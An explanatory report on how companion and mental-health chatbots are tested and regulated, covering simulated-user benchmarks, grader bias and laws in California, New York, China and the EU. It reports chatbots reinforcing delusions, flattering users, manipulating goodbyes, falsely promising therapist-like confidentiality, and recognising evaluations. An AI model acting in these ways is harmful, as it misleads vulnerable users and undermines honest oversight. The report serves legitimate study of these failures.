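OpenAI announced in *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) that it was developing tests with simulated users. In this kind of test, a second model plays the user and responds to whatever the chatbot writes. The simulated nurse might announce after Reply A that she has cancelled a visit to her sister, or complain after Reply B that the chatbot now sounds like everyone else. OpenAI makes its simulated users adversarial, and the grader checks every chatbot reply.

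The resulting score is the share of replies that comply with the policy, which can be high even when many conversations contain a failure. If 98% of replies comply and failures occur at random, a conversation with 40 replies has a 55% chance of containing at least one failure (1 − 0.98⁴⁰). Failures probably cluster, so fewer conversations would be affected but some would go very badly. A developer should also report the share of conversations with any failure.

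OpenAI's 2026 results are mixed but mostly encouraging. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in ChatGPT in August, did about as well as the model it replaced on emotional reliance and general mental health, but significantly worse on self-harm. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, reports that GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in all three areas. Two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, showed no significant change from their predecessors.

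OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol despite the worse self-harm result. It had seen no increase in undesirable replies in experiments with real users, and it promised to investigate the discrepancy. The simulated users may have been unrealistically difficult. But experiments with real users can also miss an increase in bad replies when the relevant conversations are this rare. OpenAI earlier estimated that about 500 in every million messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. If the chatbot answered 2% of those badly, a 30% increase would mean 13 bad replies per million messages instead of 10, which could easily be chance. OpenAI would need to examine many millions of messages to be confident that nothing had changed.

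Other tests suggest that long conversations are harder for chatbots. Sword Health, a digital health company, worked with clinical psychologists to build MindEval, a test in which models act as therapists for simulated patients. The 12 models it tested did worse in conversations of 40 turns than in conversations of 20. Companionship is different from therapy, but companion chatbots talk with users for even longer, which gives them more chances to make mistakes.

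Some problems are visible only across separate conversations. In May 2026 OpenAI described "safety summaries", short notes about earlier warning signs that help ChatGPT interpret a later request. According to OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), safe replies improved by 39% in tests of suicide and self-harm that spanned several conversations. (If this is a relative improvement, it could mean a rise from 50% to about 70%, or from 20% to 28%.)

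The summaries cover only self-harm and harm to others, but emotional reliance also develops over time. A grader could read the widower's conversation with his companion chatbot from any one evening and find nothing wrong, because the worrying signs are that he talks to it for three hours every day and no longer goes to the card game. To test for this, evaluators would need simulated users who return over many weeks and whose lives change between conversations.

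### What independent tests found

Developers benefit from good scores on their own tests, so outside evaluations are a useful check. The largest comes from Transluce, a non-profit research lab, which published its results in August 2026. Transluce created 157 simulated users, many with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, and had them talk to 77 model variants released between May 2024 and July 2026 by American and Chinese developers. Automated graders scored more than 50,000 conversations for 14 behaviours, which Transluce had defined with over 30 clinical experts.

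The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of the simulated conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Transluce found almost no cases in which newer models endorsed or facilitated suicide. Many of the remaining problems arose when a model treated the user's situation as a practical task, for example by helping with a farewell note.

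These differences are large and in the same direction as OpenAI's results. However, the number of conversations makes the results look more precise than they are. If Transluce divided the conversations evenly, each model variant had only about four with each simulated user. The 157 users can cover many kinds of crisis, but more conversations with them wouldn't show how a model would respond to a kind of person the designers hadn't thought of.

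DistressBench, a test from the data company Scale AI, appears to give a less favourable result. Voss (2026), in *35% of AI Chatbots Fail Mental Crisis Interventions*, reports that in 35% of test conversations, leading models recognised a mental health crisis but didn't refer the user to help such as a suicide hotline. (The headline is wrong, because the figure is a share of conversations, not chatbots.) The problem was worst in conversations with several turns, where models tended to offer sympathy instead of a referral.

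Transluce, by contrast, found that newer models were much more likely to connect users with human support. Both findings can be true, because a behaviour can become more common and still be missing in a third of cases. A model can also avoid encouraging suicide without mentioning a hotline.

The way evaluators reach a model can also change its score. Most use the developer interface, which programmers use to build products, while the public uses an app. Transluce had special access to both and found that, apart from banners showing crisis resources, models were not generally safer in the apps. If the app displays a hotline number above the conversation, a test that checks only the model's reply will record a missing referral even though the user would have seen one.

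A similar disagreement concerns teenagers. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories of its tests for users under 18, including emotional reliance. In October, the child safety group Common Sense Media called ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk after finding that it failed in five key areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). Both findings can be true, because OpenAI was measuring progress since its previous model, while Common Sense Media was judging whether the product was good enough.

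### Tests of companionship

Most of these tests concern emergencies. Two benchmarks from 2025 come closer to everyday companionship, though their scores are for models that are now old.

Researchers at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, built INTIMA from 368 messages that users might send to a companion chatbot, covering 31 behaviours such as naming the chatbot or confiding in it. They classified each reply as reinforcing companionship, maintaining boundaries or neither. Every model they tested reinforced companionship more often than it maintained boundaries.

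The two tests set different thresholds, which is why this result can look inconsistent with the 97% that GPT-5 scored on OpenAI's test. If a user names her chatbot Rosie and it answers warmly to the name, INTIMA can count that as reinforcing companionship. OpenAI counts a reply as a failure only if it breaks the policy on unhealthy dependence. Any companion app will reinforce companionship to some degree, so INTIMA is better for describing how a chatbot relates to people than for deciding whether it harms them.

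HumaneBench, from the organisation Building Humane Technology, uses 800 scenarios to test whether models follow principles such as respecting the user's attention and protecting long-term wellbeing. Its developers ran each model three times: with its ordinary behaviour, with instructions to prioritise wellbeing, and with instructions to disregard it. About two-thirds of the models became actively harmful when instructed to disregard wellbeing.

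That result is especially relevant to companion apps, many of which run on a general model with added instructions that give it a name, a personality and a romantic history with the user. A good score for the general model doesn't show how it behaves when it plays a jealous boyfriend, so the app's developer has to test the finished character.

OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) describes a broader test, an open benchmark developed with more than 80 licensed mental health experts, and argues that most earlier evaluations concentrated on emergencies. The benchmark covers everyday stress, difficult relationships and supporting someone else, and OpenAI included it in its October system card, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026). That range should make it harder for a chatbot to score well simply by being cautious. A chatbot that gave the nurse only a hotline number might pass a test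 for emotional reliance, but it would be useless to her.

### When the grader or the test is at fault

A model grader may share the faults of the chatbot it grades. If a developer trained both on similar data, the chatbot may produce long, soothing replies that the grader scores highly, and both may fail to detect the same dangerous advice. The grader's scores would then rise as the chatbot got better at producing such replies. Model graders can also be more lenient than clinicians overall, as in the calculation above.

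*HealthBench-Psych* (2026), a set of mental health conversations that clinicians reviewed, uses models from several companies as graders. Using several graders removes the bias of any one company's model but not a bias that all of them share, so developers still need people to check replies. These checks should include some replies that passed, because checking only the failures would never reveal bad replies that the graders passed.

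Chatbots may also behave differently when a conversation looks like a test. In OpenAI's simulation of coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 8.8% of cases, compared with 0.75% in the original traffic, which came from a mixture of models. The rate may differ for emotional conversations, but a simulated user who mentions her loneliness, her sister and her cancelled plans in three tidy messages may be easy to recognise. Transluce used anonymised data on how people talk to ChatGPT and Claude about mental health to make its simulated users more realistic.

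### Do good replies help the people who receive them?

Even a perfect grader with realistic users would only show that a reply matches what experts recommend. Most clinicians would probably prefer Reply B, but it could be bad for the nurse if she stopped ringing her sister because of years of belittling. Sound advice can also hurt when a chatbot keeps repeating it. The woman in Chen and Hiniker's study felt rejected when her companion kept telling her to love someone in the real world, though each message would score well on a rubric that rewards encouraging human contact.

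Criteria that penalise uncritical agreement have better support than those that penalise claims of a personal bond. In experiments by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, people who received replies that endorsed their behaviour became less willing to repair a quarrel. This is good evidence for penalising uncritical agreement, at least if most of those quarrels were worth repairing. In a month-long trial by Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, relationship-seeking replies increased attachment but made no measurable difference to emotional or social health. Penalising such replies may protect unusually vulnerable people, or it may just make chatbots colder.

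Those trials tested single behaviours. To validate a benchmark, researchers would have to show that people do better with a chatbot that scores higher on it. Neither OpenAI nor Transluce reported such a check when announcing its results. They compared their graders with human judgements and their simulations with real conversations. These comparisons are necessary, but they don't measure what happened to users afterwards.

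The wider research doesn't fill this gap. SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026) describes a review of 119 papers on the mental health harms of chatbots, published in August 2026 by Alexander Diel, John Torous, Pim Cuijpers and others. The reviewers catalogued 22 kinds of harm, but concluded that it remains unclear how often sycophancy, bias and invented facts occur or how they affect users. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) also notes how little is known about chatbots' effects on their users' beliefs and mental health. A developer can reasonably use these tests to catch indefensible replies, such as one that encourages suicide, but has no comparable basis for claiming that raising its emotional reliance score from 90% to 97% has made its users less isolated.

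Companies could test how a new version affects users, because they already release new versions to some users before others. They could choose those users at random, ask for their consent, and survey both groups about loneliness and contact with friends several weeks later. Surveying all users would barely register a change among the 0.15% who are heavily attached, since a 10-point gain for them would raise the average by only 0.015 points. Companies would instead have to recruit people who showed signs of attachment before the new version was released. A precise result requires about 500 such people per group, and a company should be able to find them, since OpenAI estimated that ChatGPT had more than a million every week.

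## The standards companies and lawmakers have set

A company is more likely to pay for such a survey if it counts its users' wellbeing as part of its own success. Several companies have said publicly what they want their chatbots to do for people. Lawmakers have mostly defined failure instead, by listing what a chatbot must not do.

### OpenAI and the returning user

OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) rejects time spent and clicks as measures of success. The company cares more about whether people leave having done what they came for, and says that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. Its examples are preparing for a difficult talk with a boss, understanding lab results and untangling one's thoughts, all of which a person can finish. But if a widower comes for company, OpenAI can't tell from its logs whether he found it.

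OpenAI also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, which it takes as a sign that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". Return visits are a form of engagement, so the company has rejected one measure of engagement and kept another. The two measures still differ. In Chai's tests, the reward model that lengthened conversations the most improved retention the least, so a company that tracks return visits has less reason to drag out a conversation. But people also return because they are lonely or anxious, so the woman who brings ChatGPT a new worry every night is an ideal user by this measure.

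Daily return also gives extra weight to people like her. If someone who visits twice a month starts visiting every day, she adds 28 visits a month, as many as OpenAI would gain from 14 new people who visit twice a month. A team that wants more daily users could therefore reach its goal by making occasional users dependent, even if nobody on the team intends to.

OpenAI has had targets of this kind. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, had set staff a goal in October of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. This doesn't contradict the August statement, which never promised to ignore return visits, but it makes the statement less reassuring because people work towards the numbers their managers set.

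OpenAI argues that its goals match its users' goals because people who find ChatGPT helpful will keep subscribing. That is true of many users, but attachment can also keep people subscribing, as the protests over GPT-4o showed. OpenAI ends its statement with a better standard, one that few people would measure by how often someone logs in. It asks whether its staff would feel reassured if someone they loved turned to ChatGPT for support.

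### The Model Spec and Claude's constitution

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company's models should behave. In October 2025 OpenAI revised it to say explicitly that a model should support and respect users' real-world relationships. The revised version discourages language that could isolate people or make them rely emotionally on the chatbot. A chatbot would clearly break this rule if it told the nurse that her sister has her own life but that it will never be too busy for her.

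The Model Spec also covers the company's own motives. According to *Our approach to the Model Spec*, a principle called "No other objectives" commits OpenAI to optimising replies for the user's benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". The word "non-beneficial" sensibly allows for time that a user enjoys, but the principle doesn't specify how to decide which time is good for the user.

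Anthropic published its equivalent, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), in January 2026. *Claude's Constitution* describes the values and behaviour the company intends Claude to have, and Anthropic uses it in training. Anthropic warns that technology can easily serve people's short-term interests at the expense of their long-term ones. It wants Claude to be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend is, and argues that people return to such friends because the friends add something to their lives, not out of compulsion.

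This standard expresses the distinction between liking and wanting in everyday language, and it is more demanding than counting return visits. To apply it, Anthropic would have to ask users about their lives or study them over time.

Claude's constitution accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection, so Claude needn't teach programming to someone who only wants working code. If a person relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support. This is the considered-preference view of wellbeing, and it has the same weakness, since a long relationship with a chatbot can change what a user would endorse.

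Both documents are statements of intention. They give critics a standard to hold the company to, but a company can sincerely intend to meet that standard and still train a chatbot that flatters people, as OpenAI did in April 2025.

### Products sold as entertainment

Other companies are more comfortable with engagement as a goal. Meta's engineers, for instance, stated it as their goal for the company's AI characters. *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026) reports that a US Justice Department office, in a bankruptcy filing, described Character.AI as an entertainment platform for "immersive" experiences with fictional or imagined characters. According to the filing, the platform has 12 million monthly users, who spend an average of two hours a day on it.

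An entertainment company would be very pleased if people used its chatbots for two hours a day, while a company that wants people to get back to their lives would be worried. Both aims are honest, and many people watch television for longer than that. But Character.AI also hosted a chatbot that posed as a therapist, and users who believe it is one will expect it to meet a therapist's standards, whatever the company calls its platform.

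### California: disclosure and crisis handling

California's SB 243 was the first state law aimed mainly at companion chatbots. It defines them broadly, as systems that give human-like replies, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several interactions. It excludes some video game characters, simple voice assistants and bots that companies use only for customer service.

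California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), the text of the law, imposes four main duties. An operator has to:

- tell users that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person would otherwise take it for a human
- have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and publish the details
- tell users it knows are minors that they are talking to an AI, and remind them at least every three hours to take a break
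- take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from showing those minors sexual images or telling them to engage in sexual conduct

Anyone whom a violation injures can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. Most of the law took effect on 1 January 2026.

SB 243 defines failure as deception about being an AI, a mishandled crisis or sexual content for children. It doesn't limit engagement-driven design. An early draft would have required operators to take reasonable steps to keep chatbots from giving unpredictable rewards or encouraging more use, but legislators removed this before passing the bill. A chatbot can tell an adult that it misses her and plead with her not to leave without breaking any of the law's specific rules, as long as she knows it is an AI. The break reminders do little for a teenager who spends two hours with a companion every evening, because they appear only after three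 hours of continuous use.

From July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they made and describe their protocols. The number of referrals is a poor measure of safety. Suppose 1,000 users of one app express suicidal thoughts and the app refers 900 of them, while 10,000 users of a larger app do so and it refers 2,000. The larger app reports more than twice as many referrals, although it failed to refer four in five of those users. A reader would also need to know how many people needed help, but the law limits the annual report to a list of items that doesn't include this number.

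California went further in September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed legislation requiring chatbot developers to publish annual assessments of the risks to children and submit their products to independent audits, according to Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026). Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that developers must also show how they tried to remove the risks. The same package of bills included limits on chatbot sessions, according to Lecher (2026) in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*.

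### New York: twelve forbidden features

New York's first law on the subject took effect on 5 November 2025, according to Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws “RAISE” the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*. It resembles SB 243. New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) requires a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services. A separate section, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Notifications* (2026), requires operators to tell all users, including adults, that they are not communicating with a human. The notice must appear at the start of an interaction, but need not do so more than once a day, and must be repeated every three hours if the interaction continues.

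The second law, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026, regulates how chatbots behave in conversation. From 1 January 2027, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) prohibits twelve "unsafe" features for users under 18. Some are dangerous, such as promoting self-harm or encouraging a child to keep conversations secret. Others cover most of what makes a chatbot a companion: suggesting that it is human or feels human emotions, implying a personal relationship, giving personal opinions, making emotional appeals and flattering the user. The law covers general assistants as well as companion apps.

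A chatbot that told a 17-year-old "I missed you" would break these rules, even if the user knew it was part of a story. The ban also covers fictional human characters, such as a ship's surgeon. Even "Welcome back, how did the interview go?" might be illegal, because the law bars chatbots from using personal matters that a minor mentioned in an earlier session or more than twelve hours before.

That ban on memory could backfire. If a girl says on Monday that she has been cutting herself and on Tuesday asks how to hide marks on her arm, the chatbot needs to remember the first message to answer the second safely. OpenAI's safety summaries are meant for such cases. The section on memory covers information about a user's mental health and has no exception for safety. The state's attorney general can issue regulations and should clarify this before a company turns off a useful safeguard.

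Only one of the law's twelve items mentions engagement directly, and it prohibits replies that optimise engagement in ways that "supersede" the chatbot's safety guardrails. Companies largely design their own guardrails, so a company with weak ones could push engagement quite hard before breaking this rule. The bans on flattery and emotional appeals probably restrict engagement-driven design more, because they apply regardless of a company's guardrails.

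They are also hard to apply. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit, told Levy that several categories are broad or undefined, and asked "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". Clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI disagreed about a quarter of the time, even with detailed guidelines. A court that has to decide whether "That's a great question" is flattery will have no such guidelines, only the word "flattery".

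The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation and the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and of algorithms trained on it. The law doesn't specify whether violations are counted by reply, user or feature. If a chatbot flattered minors in 1,000 replies, the maximum penalty could be $25,000 if a court counted the feature as one violation, or $25 million if it counted each reply.

Operators don't have to file regular reports. Instead, the attorney general will run a website where the public can complain. Complaints may reveal crude violations, but a child who enjoys being flattered is unlikely to report it.

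### China: rules against dependence

China's rules limit engagement-driven design more directly, and for adults too. Five government agencies issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services* in April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), the measures apply to services that imitate a person's character and communication style to provide continuing emotional interaction. They don't cover work assistants, customer service or educational tools.

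Providers may not pander to users excessively, induce dependence or addiction, or damage users' real relationships. They also may not design a service to replace real social contact. Minors can't have virtual partners or family members, and children under 14 need a guardian's consent for other services of this kind. If any user shows signs of excessive dependence, the provider must remind them that they are talking to an AI and tell them every two hours how long they have been using the service.

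One provision addresses the manipulative goodbyes that De Freitas and his colleagues studied. When a user asks to leave, the service must stop promptly and not use further conversation to keep them there. A reply such as "before you go, I want to say one more thing" seems to be what the agencies had in mind, if a typed goodbye counts as a request to leave. This is a good rule because it is narrow, it is easy to test, and it takes away nothing the user wanted.

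The ban on damaging relationships will be much harder to enforce. If the widower drops out of his card game after six months with a companion, the authorities would have to decide whether the chatbot caused it. Researchers still disagree about such effects, even after trials with thousands of people. In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (2026), the Chinese scholars Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin find the definitions imprecise and the criteria for identifying vulnerable users too simple. They would take a user's mental state into account. For example, a depressed 30-year-old may need more protection than a cheerful 75-year-old.

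Providers must submit safety assessments to the authorities before launch and again when they reach one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The assessments cover users' ages and how long they use the service. This information would be very useful to the public, but the public can't read the assessments. Ordinary fines are small. The maximum of 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) applies only when a violation harms someone's life or health, and an app that earned as much as Enjoy-AI Town did in November would earn that amount in about seven hours. The authorities can also order a provider to stop offering the service, which is a far more serious threat.

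These rules have drawbacks that a wellbeing scale wouldn't measure. They ban content that violates "socialist core values" as well as content that encourages suicide, so a companion can also fail because of what it says about politics. In a life-threatening situation, the provider must contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. This could save lives, but it requires the company to monitor private conversations, and someone who confides in a chatbot because she can't tell her family may stop confiding in anyone.

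### Europe and the Federal Trade Commission

The European Union's AI Act is a general law, but two of its rules matter for companion chatbots. Developers must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI unless this is obvious. The Act also bans using manipulative or deceptive techniques, or exploiting vulnerabilities such as age or disability, when this distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A possessive reply to a goodbye that keeps a user chatting for another ninety seconds would hardly fall under this ban, but months of such replies to an isolated teenager might, though a regulator would have to link them to the harm.

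European regulators have also used privacy law. Italy fined Replika's developer €5 million, partly over its age checks, according to *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026).

The differences between these rules are easiest to see side by side.

| Rules | Whom they protect | Limits on engagement-driven design | What companies must report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | All users, with extra duties for known minors | Break reminders for minors | Crisis referrals and protocols, from July 2027 |
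| California, September 2026 package | Minors | Limits on chatbot sessions | Published annual risk assessments, with independent audits |
| New York, 2025 law | All users | None | Nothing regular |
| New York, 2026 law | Minors | Bans on flattery, claimed relationships and engagement that overrides guardrails | Nothing regular |
| China, 2026 measures | All users, with extra duties for minors and older people | Bans on inducing dependence and obstructing exit | Safety assessments, to the authorities |
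| EU, AI Act | All users | Ban on manipulation that causes or is likely to cause significant harm | Nothing specific to companions |

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025. It ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Character.AI's developer and xAI, to explain how they make money from engagement and how they test for harm to children. Companies have to answer these orders, which the FTC can use to study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law.

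The agency has since opened a broader investigation, separate from its inquiry into companion chatbots, that covers OpenAI, Anthropic and others. Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026) says it concerns the dangers their technology may pose to consumers. In October 2026 eight states sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults in violation of consumer protection law.

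### Unsafe by design, or worth protecting?

Several consumer groups argue that companion chatbots are unsafe for children by design, because the danger comes from the simulated relationship itself and better handling of crises can't remove it. Common Sense Media and researchers at Stanford tested Character.AI, Replika and a similar app, Nomi, and concluded in April 2025 that nobody under 18 should use such products. Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) supported New York's bill because the bill would stop chatbots from simulating companionship with minors. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigned for the bill, reports that more than 20 organisations and over 300 mental health practitioners in the state endorsed it.

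The evidence for this position is limited. Kirk and colleagues found that relationship-seeking made adults more attached but no worse off on average, and none of the trials described earlier included children. The groups can answer that children are more easily misled, and that a company should have to show a product is safe before giving it to them. This is a reasonable argument for caution, though it is stronger for a 10-year-old than for a 17-year-old.

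Some critics fear that broad rules will remove useful products. In October 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter California bill because he thought its restrictions might unintentionally ban minors from using chatbots. A lonely teenager who loses a companion chatbot might switch to a less careful one from a company that ignores the law, rather than find a friend or a therapist.

Businesses worry that SB 243 will cover their chatbots by accident. Crowell & Moring's *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities*, written before Newsom signed the bill, gives the hypothetical example of a hotel's virtual concierge that guests like so much they keep chatting. The final law exempts bots used "only" for customer service, and a concierge that asks about a guest's divorce may no longer qualify for that exemption. But the hotel can avoid this by limiting the concierge to hotel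 matters, so this worry is a weaker objection than the loss of support.

Protecting minors also affects adults. Under New York's new law, an operator can't offer features prohibited for minors to anyone until it has checked that the person is an adult, and ticking a box isn't enough. A 40-year-old who wants a companion with a memory will have to prove her age. Operators must offer at least one method that avoids government identity documents or keeps the user anonymous to the operator, and in most cases they must delete the information immediately. Some people will still refuse, especially if they are embarrassed about using a companion.

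Notices that a chatbot is not human can also hurt adults who are attached to a companion. New York now requires a notice every day they use it. That harm is small enough to accept if the notice prevents someone else from being deceived.

### What outsiders can check

Anyone can test what a chatbot says. A researcher can open an account as a 15-year-old and check whether the notices appear, how the chatbot responds to a goodbye, and whether it claims to have feelings. De Freitas and his colleagues tested goodbyes similarly. But even 200 tests of one app without a failure would be consistent with a failure rate of about 1.5% (roughly 3/200), and researchers can't learn from a new account how the chatbot treats someone it has talked to for a year.

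Outside tests can also catch a chatbot making false promises. *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) describes a Character.AI chatbot that posed as a therapist and promised testers from two consumer groups that whatever they shared would stay between them. The company's bankruptcy has shown that users can't rely on such a promise. A bidder has offered $10 million for the platform and nearly all its consumer data, including the chat histories of more than 21 million US accounts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026). The attorneys general of 42 jurisdictions have objected, and the court has ordered an independent privacy expert to review any sale.

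These users may have enjoyed and benefited from their conversations, and would have scored the chatbot highly on every measure in this field. But none of those measures covers what happens to a confession after the conversation ends. A developer that takes users' interests seriously has to make confidentiality one of its standards, and its chatbot should describe the company's actual policy when asked.

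Only the company that runs a chatbot can see most of the facts about how it affects people in ordinary use. The company knows how many hours its heaviest users spend, which signals it used in training, which version won an A/B test and why managers chose to release it. OpenAI's estimate of how many users are heavily attached to ChatGPT relies on its own traffic, definition and detector, so nobody outside the company can recalculate it. Joanne Jang, who worked on model behaviour at OpenAI, promised in *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships* that the company would openly share what it learned about such relationships. OpenAI has published a good deal since then, but it still chooses what to publish.

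Outsiders get some of this information in other ways. Volunteers can donate their chat logs, as some Character.AI users did for the Stanford survey, though volunteers may differ from other users. Auditors may see more under California's new law, depending on what companies have to show them. Chinese officials receive figures on how long people use each service. Lawsuits and bankruptcies also produce documents, one of which included the figure of two hours a day on Character.AI.

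A company could widen access by running outside researchers' analyses on its own servers and releasing only aggregate results. Handing over the chats themselves would repeat the problem with the Character.AI sale. The company could start by publishing the distribution of use across users instead of a single average, the share of people who keep chatting after saying goodbye, and an estimate, checked by clinicians, of how many users in crisis never received a referral.
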